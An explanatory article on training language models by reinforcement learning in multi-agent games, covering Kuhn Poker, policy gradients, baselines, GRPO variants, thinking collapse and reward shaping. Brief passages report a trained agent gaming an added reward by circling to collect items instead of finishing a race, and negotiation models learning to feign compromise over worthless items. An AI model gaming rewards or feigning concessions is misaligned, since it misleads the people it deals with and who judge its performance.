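# Training language models by reinforcement learning in multi-agent games: how rewards, opponents and curricula shape play

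## How a language model learns from playing games

In reinforcement learning on games, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plays a game in text against one or more other players. A training program then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in successful games and less likely to write what it wrote in unsuccessful ones. The games range from tic-tac-toe and three-card poker to Werewolf and haggling over resources. The rules determine who won, or how many chips each player won or lost, and training uses that result, so nobody has to mark individual moves as good or bad. Most of the studies date from 2025 and 2026 and use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with about 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

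A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. In a game, the model is a policy, a rule that gives probabilities for what to write or do in each situation. Below, "the policy" always means the model in training. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it that determine these probabilities.

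A language model can also learn a game by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer takes recorded moves of strong or winning players and raises the model's probability of producing each token in them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this token-by-token copying with reinforcement learning, which scores a response as a whole and can also make bad responses less likely. Lambert is writing about training on human preferences, but the contrast holds for games too.

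### The rules of Kuhn Poker

Many of the studies use Kuhn Poker, which Harold Kuhn devised in 1950 as the smallest poker game worth analysing. The deck has three cards, ranked king, queen, jack from high to low. Each of the two players antes one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. Only one bet, of one chip, can be made in a hand. A player facing the bet either calls by adding a chip or folds and gives up the pot, so a hand can play out in only five ways.

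| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| passes | bets | folds | second player wins 1 chip |
| passes | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bets | folds | | first player wins 1 chip |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 chips |

### One episode, step by step

An episode is one complete play of a game, from the deal to the final result. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training framework for games, prints the text that its model receives in Kuhn Poker, so readers can follow a hand closely. The game engine, an ordinary program that holds the cards and enforces the rules, seats the model first and deals it a jack. It then writes out the rules, the model's seat and card, the betting so far, the legal actions (pass or bet), and the format for the answer.

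The model writes out its reasoning, then gives its move between two markers. The whole response counts as one turn. The move is a single word, but the reasoning can be long. A version of the model that Yuan and colleagues trained on tic-tac-toe averaged about 1,700 tokens a response.

The engine now extracts the move and checks it against the legal actions. In this framework, a response in the wrong format ends the game with a reward of −10, far worse than any loss at cards, and a correctly formatted one receives 0.05. In *SPIRAL*, a similar framework, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested their model against a fixed outside opponent before any training. It won 17.5% of games of tic-tac-toe and 21.5% of Kuhn Poker, while a program choosing moves at random won 24.5% and 31.3%. Unreadable or illegal moves would explain why the model did worse than random play, and some of the early improvement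 in such experiments is probably just the model learning to answer in the right format.

Suppose the policy bluffs by betting with its jack, which can never win a showdown. The engine records the bet and writes a new prompt from the other player's point of view, showing that player's card but not the policy's. The other player holds the queen and folds, so the policy wins one chip. This number, computed from the result under the rules, is the outcome reward. If the other player had held the king and called, the policy would have lost two chips.

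The trainer collects a batch of games, changes the weights slightly, and lets the updated model play the next batch. Liu and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion parameters with 400 updates of 128 samples each, which took about 25 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

### From the result to a change in the weights

The rule for changing the weights is the policy gradient, in its simplest form an algorithm of 1992 called REINFORCE:

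$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,(R-b)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $J$ for the average reward the policy earns with them. The text given to the model at its turn $t$ is $s_t$, its response, including the reasoning, is $y_t$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that response. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability is the direction in which to change the weights to make the response more likely. $R$ is the reward of the episode and $b$ is a baseline, the reward that was expected. The update multiplies each turn's gradient by $R-b$, which measures how much better than expected the game went, adds up the turns, averages over many episodes, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. If the game went worse than expected, $R-b$ is negative and the response becomes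 less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the method to supervised learning in which the model's own actions are the examples, each weighted by how well it turned out.

How the engine deals and how the opponent decides affect the update only through the texts that come up and the final reward. The formula has no term for either, so the opponent can be a person, a program or another language model, and training doesn't require knowing how it works.

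This training signal is noisy because it reinforces or discourages every token in an episode equally, whether the reasoning was sound or nonsense, and luck decides much of the result. For example, against a cautious opponent who bets or calls only with the king, bluffing with the jack wins one chip if the opponent has the queen and loses two if the opponent has the king, an average loss of half a chip. Passing with the jack always loses one chip. Bluffing is therefore the better move even though it loses chips on average, but a single hand isn't enough to show this.

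A baseline makes it easier to compare bluffing with passing. If the policy currently bluffs with half its jacks, its expected result when it holds one is a loss of three quarters of a chip. The advantage is the actual result minus that expected result. A successful bluff has an advantage of +1.75 and a failed one −1.25, which averages to +0.25, while passing has −0.25. On average, training therefore makes bluffing more likely and passing less likely. The baseline is even more clearly needed in a bargaining game where scores run from 0 to 10, because without it every episode that scored above 0 would make its own moves more likely, even if it ended in a poor deal.

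Subtracting a baseline does not bias the result, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so giving every response the same bonus cancels out on average and changes only the noise. Real systems rarely know the right expectation for each card, so they estimate it from a running average of past results, from separate averages for each role, or, in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from other responses sampled from the same starting point.

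Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the penalty for a single token as $\beta$ times the difference between the logarithm of the token's probability under the policy and the logarithm of its probability under the reference. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference does, the penalty at that token is about 0.69$\beta$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

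In training on human preferences, the penalty mainly stops the policy from exploiting errors in a learned model of what people like. A game needs no such model because its rules compute the reward. The remaining concern is that training could erase the model's earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty ($\beta=0$), the objective makes no reference to the starting model, so it does not guard against this loss.

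Yuan and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to 0.2, while Liu and colleagues set it to zero. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) partly explains the difference: dropping the penalty is often justified for base models, which have only learned to predict text, but less so for models that have already been fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues did start their main runs from base models. But they also dropped the penalty when training a Llama model already tuned to follow instructions, and its average score on reasoning tests still rose slightly, from 23.9% to 25.9%. The penalty is therefore not indispensable, but the two frameworks differ in too many other ways to show what effect it has in games.

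### How this differs from training on mathematics

The same method became popular through mathematics, where the model receives a problem and writes one response, and a checker compares the answer with the known solution. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each new state as the previous text plus the token the model has chosen, so the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling.

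The model writes only part of a game's transcript. It acts, the environment responds, and it acts again, often many times before it receives any reward. Yuan and colleagues planned for about 16 turns of 2,048 tokens each, which fills their model's context window of 32,768 tokens. Game length also changes with the policy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the average game lasted 1.7 moves before training and 9.6 at the end, so late in training the model met positions it had hardly ever reached at the start.

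Hidden information adds a difficulty that school mathematics does not have. A player who holds the jack sees the same text whether the opponent holds the queen or the king, so the player must choose one strategy for both cases. Sometimes the best strategy is to choose randomly between moves.

Training on games differs from training on mathematics mainly because the policy's environment includes another player, who may also be learning. A mathematics problem has the same answer on every attempt, but the value of a bluff depends on how often the opponent calls. If the opponent adapts, a habit that won chips last week may lose them now. Progress is also harder to measure. When Liu and colleagues trained a model by self-play, with copies of it in both seats, the current model won 52.3% of games against a slightly earlier version of itself near the start and 50.9% near the end. Over the same period,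 its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that did not change, rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. A flat reward curve in mathematics training means the model is not improving, but in self-play it can hide a large improvement that only games against outside opponents reveal.

### Zero-sum games, general-sum games and equilibrium

Kuhn Poker is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a clear standard of good play, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

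In Kuhn Poker, equilibrium play requires randomness. The second player always bets or calls with the king, calls a bet with the queen one time in three, and bluffs with the jack one time in three when the first player has passed. At that bluffing rate, a first player who passes with the queen loses a third of a chip on average whether they plan to fold to a bet or call it, so they can't exploit the bluffing by choosing one over the other. The first player has many equilibrium strategies. One is to pass at first with every card and then, facing a bet, to call always with the king, one time in three with the queen, and never with the jack. Acting first is a slight disadvantage that costs the first player an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand at equilibrium.

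Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. It is how much more a best-responding opponent can win against the strategy than at equilibrium. The cautious second player from the example above never bluffs and folds everything but the king. The first player's best reply is to bluff with every jack, pass with the queen and fold it to a bet, and take the ante with the king. This earns the first player 1/6 of a chip per hand instead of the equilibrium loss of 1/18, so the cautious strategy has an exploitability of 2/9 of a chip.

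Low exploitability limits how much a policy can lose to any opponent, which is different from winning as much as possible against a particular one. A policy trained only against the cautious player should learn to bluff with every jack, which will do very well against that player but lose chips to anyone who calls with the queen.

In a general-sum game, the players can gain or lose together, as in trade. Some of these games are fully cooperative, such as Hanabi, a card game with a shared score that Yuan and colleagues also used for training. Equilibrium is a weaker guide in general-sum games because a game can have several equilibria, and the definition does not choose between them. Suppose two players split ten coins by naming their shares at the same time, and both get nothing if the claims exceed ten. Five and five is an equilibrium, but so is nine and one, because the player left with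 one coin would get nothing by asking for more. Two policies that have settled on different splits will fail to agree. Exploitability is also harder to interpret, since the other player's gain need not be the policy's loss. Studies of bargaining and trade therefore report other measures, such as the policy's own gain, the joint gain or the share of games that end in a deal.

### History

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls, each with private values for the items. They trained small recurrent networks to imitate the people, then trained them further with REINFORCE, using the points won minus a running average. The training partner was a fixed copy of the imitation model, because updating both sides made the language drift away from human English. They also added a round of imitation after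 every four reinforcement updates. The resulting model beat its training partner by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people it scored 4.3 to their 5.0, no better than the imitation model's 4.7, and fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal (67.3%, compared with 76.5% for the imitation model). People often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent, and the simulated partner had not prepared the model for this. Without being programmed to do so, the models also learned to ask for items worth nothing to them and later give them up as a show of compromise.

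Five years later Meta's system Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it scored more than double the human average across 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its language model had learned by imitating messages from human games and received no reward for winning. A separate planner, which did learn through self-play, chose the moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the system close to human play because a policy learned through self-play may settle on conventions that people do not share. In finite two-player zero-sum games, certain self-play algorithms converge to a policy that nobody can beat on average, but there is no such guarantee where cooperation matters. Researchers next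 trained the large language model itself on game results. An early case, which Liu and colleagues cite, is SPAG, a 2024 method in which a model played a single word game, Adversarial Taboo, against itself and learned offline, from games collected beforehand. In 2025, after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had shown how much reinforcement learning with checkable answers could improve mathematical reasoning, researchers took up online training on several games, in which each update uses games that the current model has just played. In SPIRAL and MARSHAL, the model that writes the reasoning also picks the move, without a separate planner, and the result of the game changes its weights.

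### TextArena, a common source of games

Such training needs games that run entirely in text, and many researchers take them from *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source collection built for both testing and training. It had at least 57 games at its release and 74 by the time of the paper, of which 16 were for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more. *AutoHarness* (2026) lists 145, counting easier and harder variants of the same game. The interface follows OpenAI Gym, a standard format for reinforcement learning environments, and runs the episode described above as a short loop. The program gets the current player and what that player sees from the environment, passes the text to that player's model, sends the reply back, and repeats until the game ends and the environment returns the rewards.

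Liu and colleagues took tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a resource-trading game called Simple Negotiation from TextArena. Yuan and colleagues used OpenSpiel, an older library of games, and a newer benchmark called VS-Bench. Both groups used Kuhn Poker but set it up differently. In Yuan and colleagues' version, an episode is one hand, and the reward is the number of chips won or lost. In Liu and colleagues' version, an episode runs over several deals so that the model can take the opponent's earlier play into account, and the reward depends only on whether the model wins, loses or draws.

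## Turning the result of a game into a change in the model

Each player receives one reward at the end of a game of tic-tac-toe, but the model may have written five long responses during the game. Working out how much each response contributed to the result is called credit assignment. Self-play complicates this because the model plays both sides, which rarely have equal chances of winning. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so winning as the second player is a better performance, even though both wins score +1.

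Plain REINFORCE separates good moves from lucky ones only by averaging over many games. Most work on advantages in games is meant to remove some of the luck from the result before it is used to update the weights.

### GRPO applied to a whole game

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the task was mathematics. The policy answers the same question several times, a checker scores the answers, and each answer receives the advantage

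$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The group mean replaces the value network, a second network that the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains to predict the reward still to come. Dividing by the standard deviation mostly affects how far the weights move. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as an adaptive step size that is larger for questions whose rewards differ little.

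Yuan and colleagues describe what happens when a trainer applies this method unchanged to games. Each episode of self-play yields two records, one for each player. All records of the same game form one group, a player's total reward replaces $r_i$, and every token of every turn in a record gets the same advantage.

Eight answers to one mathematics question differ only in what the policy wrote, but eight records of Kuhn Poker also differ in the cards and the seat. A high advantage in Kuhn Poker may therefore reflect little more than the player holding the king.

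In a zero-sum game, the group mean is also useless as a baseline, because every +1 in the group has a matching −1 from the other seat and the mean is always zero. If there are no draws, the standard deviation is one. Leaving aside any format rewards, the GRPO advantage is then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the same as in REINFORCE without a baseline.

Games that award points during play create a different problem. In Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, the players share one point for each card they play correctly. If they score three points early and then waste the last turn, the unchanged formula still credits the last turn with all three points.

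### A separate baseline for each game and role

Liu and colleagues deal with the unequal seats through what they call role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). The trainer keeps a running average of results for each game $G$ and each seat $p$, and subtracts it from the result $R_p(\tau)$ of an episode $\tau$:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)\,R_p(\tau),\qquad A_{G,p}(\tau)=R_p(\tau)-b_{G,p}$$

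Three two-player games require six baselines, all starting at zero. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.95, so each average reflects mainly the last twenty or so games. The method updates the baseline before subtracting it, so the current result makes up 5% of its own baseline. The only effect is to shrink every advantage by 5%. All tokens in a player's turns in a game share the same advantage, and the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation or the response length.

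Suppose the first player wins three of four games of tic-tac-toe and loses the other. Its average result is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, and the second player's is −0.5. If the baselines have settled at these averages, the advantages are as follows.

| Record | Games | Single baseline of zero | Role baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 3 | +1 | +0.5 |
| First player loses | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Second player loses | 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
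| Second player wins | 1 | +1 | +1.5 |

With a single baseline of zero, the first player's four records add up to +2 and the second player's to −2. The update therefore pushes the policy towards whatever it wrote as first player and away from whatever it wrote as second player, regardless of quality. With role baselines, each player's advantages add up to zero. The expected results, a first-player win and a second-player loss, then have little weight, and the upset has three times as much.

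Later work has adopted the method, sometimes with the wrong justification. A baseline fixed in advance adds no bias to the gradient because it does not depend on the response, as *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally proves. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), on training social language agents by self-play, nevertheless argues that a single global baseline leads to biased gradients. Over infinitely many games, the two right-hand columns of the table would have the same effect on the model.

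Role baselines reduce noise. In the example, they lower the average squared advantage from 1 to 0.75. In any game without draws, the reduction equals the square of the baseline, so it is zero when the two seats win equally often.

A shared baseline can do far more damage elsewhere. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied cooperative teams of language models, such as a solver and a verifier working on a mathematics problem, which all receive the same final reward. They show that normalising everyone's reward with the team's overall mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies the average squared gradient of agent $k$ by roughly

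$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of the reward over the steps at which that agent was active. Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed and one agent is active only in the attempt that fails. The overall mean is 0.9 and the variance 0.09, while the agent's own mean and variance are zero, so the factor is 0.81/0.09 = 9.

In their most striking case, three separately trained 7-billion-parameter models answered questions with the help of a search agent. The team averaged 28.0% under plain GRPO, where it learned to stop calling the search agent, and 43.8% with separate statistics for each agent. In most other configurations, the gain was only a few points.

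For tic-tac-toe, the same expression gives (0.75 + 0.25)/1 = 1 for the first player and also 1 for the second. The value is 1 for any win-or-lose game in self-play, however lopsided, because every squared result is 1. Unequal seats therefore add some noise that role baselines can remove, but they can't cause runaway gradients in the way Feng and colleagues describe.

### Why the rewards must be summed before they are centred

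RAE still gives every turn of a game the same credit. In MARSHAL, Yuan and colleagues change this too. For each turn $k$ they add up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, and only then subtract a mean, taken over all turns of all records from the same seat $p$:

$$R_k^{p,i}=\sum_{j\ge k} r_j^{p,i},\qquad A_k^{p,i}=R_k^{p,i}-\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{R}^p)$$

The index $i$ numbers the records, and $\mathbf{R}^p$ is the collection of all these sums for seat $p$. A wasted last turn in Mini Hanabi no longer gets credit for points the players had already scored. Like RAE, the formula does not divide by the standard deviation. Neither does *SPICE* (2025), in which one model alternates between writing questions from documents and answering them without the documents. *SPICE* also computes advantages separately for the two roles.

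*DeepSeekMath* had already described a version of GRPO with rewards at intermediate steps, but with the operations in the opposite order. That version normalises each reward first, then adds up the normalised rewards from the current step onward. To see the difference, suppose the group consists of two games that the first player won, one in two turns with rewards of 0 and 1, and the other in four turns with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. This example omits the division by the standard deviation to keep the numbers simple.

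| Turn | Centre, then sum: short game | Centre, then sum: long game | Sum, then centre: both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | +2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | | +1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | | +2/3 | 0 |

The mean of the six rewards is 1/3. Centring the rewards before summing them subtracts this mean once for each remaining turn, so the first turn of the long game gets 1 − 4/3 = −1/3, even though that game was won. Summing first gives every turn a value of 1, so the mean is also 1 and all the advantages are zero, as they should be when both games had the same result.

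Wang and colleagues derive the general rule that, without discounting, normalising rewards before summing them makes the baseline the mean reward multiplied by the number of turns remaining. They assume that all episodes have the same length, which would make this baseline merely noisy. But games vary in length, partly because of the policy's moves.

Centring the rewards first then in effect penalises the policy by the mean reward for every extra turn, which is an incentive the rules of the game don't contain. A player who usually wins learns to finish quickly. For a player who usually loses, the mean is negative, so the penalty becomes a bonus and the player is rewarded for prolonging a lost game.

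Summing first also has a weakness, because the same mean is subtracted from every turn's sum. If a pair plays a card correctly on each of four Hanabi turns, the sums from each turn onward are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their mean is 2.5. The last correct play then gets an advantage of −1.5 because few points were left to win. This does no harm on average, but it adds noise.

Wang and colleagues, who train models for social dialogues such as asking a favour, prefer PPO because its value network can predict a different expected reward for each situation. According to their derivation, however, the network's errors also add noise, so using it reduces noise overall only if it predicts the expected reward more accurately than the simple mean does. Yuan and colleagues chose the mean partly to avoid training a value network.

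MT-GRPO, another method from 2025, centres each turn's reward against the same turn in other games. Yuan and colleagues object that few games last long enough to give a reliable mean for late turns. They trained a tic-tac-toe player with each method. The player trained with their own method scored 53.7 on tic-tac-toe and 50.5 on Mini Hanabi, which neither player had trained on, against 50.1 and 36.7 for MT-GRPO. On Kuhn Poker, MT-GRPO was slightly ahead, 40.1 to 38.8.

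### What MARSHAL's ablations found

Yuan and colleagues tested their two changes by removing one at a time and retraining. Scores run from 0 (the worst performance they observed) to 100 (the best possible). The model played against search programs in tic-tac-toe and an equilibrium player in Kuhn Poker, and with a copy of itself in Mini Hanabi. The table shows each specialist's scores on the game it trained on, with the first and second seats listed separately where they differ.

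| Training game | Full method | One reward for the whole game | One mean for both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 74.6 / 24.2 | 82.7 / 31.2 |
| Kuhn Poker | 79.0 / 22.5 | 92.5 / 21.0 | 75.4 / 19.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 53.2 | 52.5 |

These figures don't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that both changes are essential. Averaged over the two seats, the tic-tac-toe player did better with one mean for both roles (57.0 against 53.7), and the poker player did better with one reward for the whole game (56.8 against 50.8).

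The full method looks stronger on games the specialists had not trained on. With results again averaged over the seats, removing turn-level credit and scoring whole games instead lowered 10 of 15 results, and replacing role-specific means with a shared one lowered 9. Some of the drops were large. For example, the poker specialist's average on Leduc Hold'em, a bigger poker game, fell from 63.0 to 31.7 without turn-level credit and to 28.6 without role-specific means. But none of these figures comes with a spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

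Separating the roles had only a mild effect on the Hanabi specialist, which does fit the theory. Yuan and colleagues note this in their ICLR 2026 slides and attribute it to the two Hanabi players earning similar returns. Merging the roles lowered one of this specialist's five scores on other games and raised the other four.

The theory explains the effect of turn-level credit less well. In tic-tac-toe the result arrives only at the end, so the sum of rewards from any turn onward is the same, apart from small rewards for format and brevity. Turn-level credit can therefore do little to distinguish one turn from another, yet the second-seat score fell by eight points without it. The ablation also doesn't test whether to sum rewards before centring them, because the comparison model received one reward for the whole game, so the argument for summing first rests on the algebra.

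Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on their three games with RAE in place of their own estimator. The tic-tac-toe score fell from 53.1 to 48.4, and the Kuhn Poker score rose slightly, from 40.1 to 42.1. The Mini Hanabi score dropped from 54.3 to 24.9, about the score of a model never trained on Hanabi.

Their explanation is that RAE can't assign credit within a game where players score points along the way. That is probably part of the reason, but their Hanabi specialist still reached 53.2 when it learned from whole-game rewards, so something else in the RAE run must have contributed, perhaps the running baseline or the mix of games.

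### Thinking collapse

Liu and colleagues report a much more dramatic failure, which they call thinking collapse. When they trained a model with REINFORCE and no baseline, its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it answered with little more than the word "bet". When they trained another model with RAE, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about when the collapse happened. They write in the introduction that models abandon reasoning after 200 steps, but in the results section that this happens within 100. In the appendix, they report that scores on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, when the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and that the gradients fell to nearly zero after step 200. The decline most plausibly began by about step 100 and was complete by step 200.

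Scores on general reasoning fell less, from 44% to 40%, while with RAE they rose from 40% to 47%. Both runs presumably started from the same model, so the failing run must have risen to 44% before it collapsed and returned roughly to its starting score. The general tests are multiple-choice, which may be why these scores fell less than those in mathematics. A model can pick an option without any working, but it can rarely guess the answer to a competition problem.

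Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients and say that role baselines reduce the noise. Their measurements partly fit this explanation. Without baselines, the size of the gradient fluctuated before it vanished, while with RAE it stayed near 0.1. The gradient vanishes because once a model gives a one-word answer almost every time, its samples no longer differ, so training has no longer reasoning to reinforce and cannot restore it.

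It is harder to see how role baselines could have removed enough noise to prevent the collapse. In the main run with RAE, the first player won 42.7% of self-play games before training, 48.7% at step 128 and 62.4% at step 400. Baselines matching these win rates would be −0.15, −0.03 and +0.25, and would reduce the average squared advantage by about 2%, less than 0.1% and 6%. Error in the baseline, a running average over about twenty games, adds back about 2.6%. RAE should therefore have made almost no difference around the time of the collapse.

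These win rates are averages over three games, so a first-player advantage in one game could cancel a disadvantage in another. The seats may also have been less equal in the run that collapsed. Still, given these figures, unequal seats seem a weak explanation.

MARSHAL gives a second reason for doubt. When Yuan and colleagues used one mean for both roles, their models still played their training games about as well as before, even though the rewards favoured short responses. Role baselines are therefore not always necessary to prevent a collapse. MARSHAL's KL penalty could have prevented one, as could starting from a model that already reasoned at length instead of a base model, but nobody has tested the two separately.

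Other studies suggest further causes, none of which accounts for the difference between the two runs:

- *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), the paper that introduced SPAG, reports that negative advantages can make training unstable and damage a model's general language ability. Without a baseline every loss counts −1. But when the seats are equal, RAE makes a loss count −1 as well.
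- *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines a model that sets itself coding problems and solves them. Its outputs became less varied during training, and more slowly when only the solving role was updated. The likely reason is that training both roles doubles the pressure on the same weights. Liu and colleagues trained both seats in both runs, however.
- Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that reasoning also degrades in tasks with a single agent. When rewards vary little, the KL penalty and a similar term that encourages varied output dominate the update, and the model drifts towards generic reasoning that ignores the particular input. That reasoning stays varied on the surface, whereas in thinking collapse it disappears, and Liu and colleagues had no KL penalty that could have dominated.

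Chance could also explain the collapse. Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three random seeds, but not the run without baselines. If training without a KL penalty is fragile, one run may collapse and another may not, for reasons unrelated to the baseline. Repeating the runs with and without role baselines several times, both with and without the penalty, would show whether the baselines prevent the collapse. Until then, role baselines are a precaution that adds little computation, and the argument for them is sound in games where one seat has a large advantage.

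## Adding rewards to the final result

Better advantages make fuller use of a game's result, but they can't add information to it. In long games, wins can be scarce as well as noisy. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a small neural network, not a language model, to play a strategy game. Two players build armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. Self-play games averaged about 730 turns. On a full-size map, a network that starts with random moves hardly ever captures the opponent's base, so it has almost no wins to learn from.

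Reward shaping adds rewards to the one for the final result, for example for gaining territory or answering in the right format. Some designers take the extra reward from a program that computes good poker play, and others reward the policy for reading or persuading the other players in games like Werewolf.

A policy given extra rewards may pursue them at the expense of winning. Yang and colleagues describe a boat-racing game that gave points for collecting items as well as for winning. The trained program circled a small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished the race. They argue that every added reward gives the policy something new to exploit, and that rewarding only wins gives it fewer chances to do so.

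### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of extra reward that avoids this danger. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives each position a number, such as a rough estimate of how good the position is. A move from position $s$ to position $s'$ then earns, on top of any reward under the rules,

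$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. People who train language models nearly always set $\gamma$ to 1.

Adding up these extra rewards over an episode that passes through the positions $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

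Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If all final positions have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting position, so the extra rewards change every policy's total by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

Suppose a designer gives a tic-tac-toe position a potential of 0.5 if the policy threatens to complete a line, and 0 otherwise. The policy makes a threat and earns 0.5, then loses 0.5 when the opponent blocks it. It makes a second threat and earns 0.5 again. When it completes the line, it earns 1 for the win and loses the 0.5. The total is 1, the same as for a win without shaping. If the designer instead gave 0.5 for each threat and never subtracted it, the same game would earn 2, while a game won with the first threat would earn only 1.5, so the policy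 would learn to delay winning.

The potential must be zero at final positions. Otherwise, a Generals.io player could lose its base and still collect a reward for having a large army. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, the potential form is the only safe one unless the designer knows more about the task. Any other extra reward makes a worse strategy look best in at least one task.

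For the training methods described above, potential-based shaping turns out to be something familiar. With $\gamma=1$, the rewards from turn $k$ to the end of the game add up to

$$\sum_{j\ge k}\left[r_j+\Phi(s_{j+1})-\Phi(s_j)\right]=R_k-\Phi(s_k)$$

where $R_k$ is the sum without shaping. The potential acts as a baseline that depends on the position. A method with turn-level credit, like MARSHAL's, can therefore gain a less noisy signal from it, and the ideal potential is the expected result from each position. A method that gives every turn the total of the whole game, like SPIRAL's, gains almost nothing, because only the potential of the starting position survives.

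Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the guarantee to games with several learners, showing that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged even if only some players receive the extra rewards. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, one player faces an ordinary single-player task, so shaping doesn't change that player's best reply. Everyone plays a best reply at a Nash equilibrium, so the equilibria don't change either.

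The guarantee doesn't cover which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko point out that shaping can change this by changing what the learners try. This matters little in a two-player zero-sum game, since each player gets the same expected result in every equilibrium. But when two players divide ten coins, shaping could affect whether they settle on five and five or on nine and one.

Potential-based shaping also isn't guaranteed to speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested it on a simulated humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling than ordinary bonuses, so the results support using them more to guard against badly chosen weights than to learn faster.

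### A bonus for bluffing

An ordinary bonus can go wrong in Kuhn Poker. Suppose a designer thinks the policy bluffs too rarely and gives it a bonus $b$ whenever it plays second and bets with the jack after the first player has passed. The policy keeps this bonus after the hand, so the bonus isn't potential-based. A potential-based version would take it back when the hand ends.

Assume that the first player passes with every card, as in the equilibrium described earlier, and then calls a bet always with the king and with probability $c$ with the queen. Passing with the jack loses 1 chip. If the policy bets, the first player is equally likely to hold the king or the queen, so the expected result in chips is

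$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\left[-2c+(1-c)\right]=-0.5-1.5c$$

Bluffing beats passing if $c$ is below 1/3. Against a fixed opponent with $c=0.5$, a bluff is worth −1.25 and passing is worth −1, so the policy should pass. A bonus of 0.3 raises the value of the bluff to −0.95, so a policy that maximises its total reward always bluffs. Each time it holds the jack in this position, its average reward is 0.05 higher than if it passed. A designer who watches only the reward curve will see an improvement, although the policy loses an average of 0.25 more chips each time.

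Any bonus above 0.25 has this effect against this opponent, while a smaller one does not change the best reply. But against an opponent who calls at the equilibrium rate of 1/3, bluffing and passing are worth the same, so even the smallest bonus makes the policy always bluff. Games in which good players must randomise are therefore especially sensitive to added rewards.

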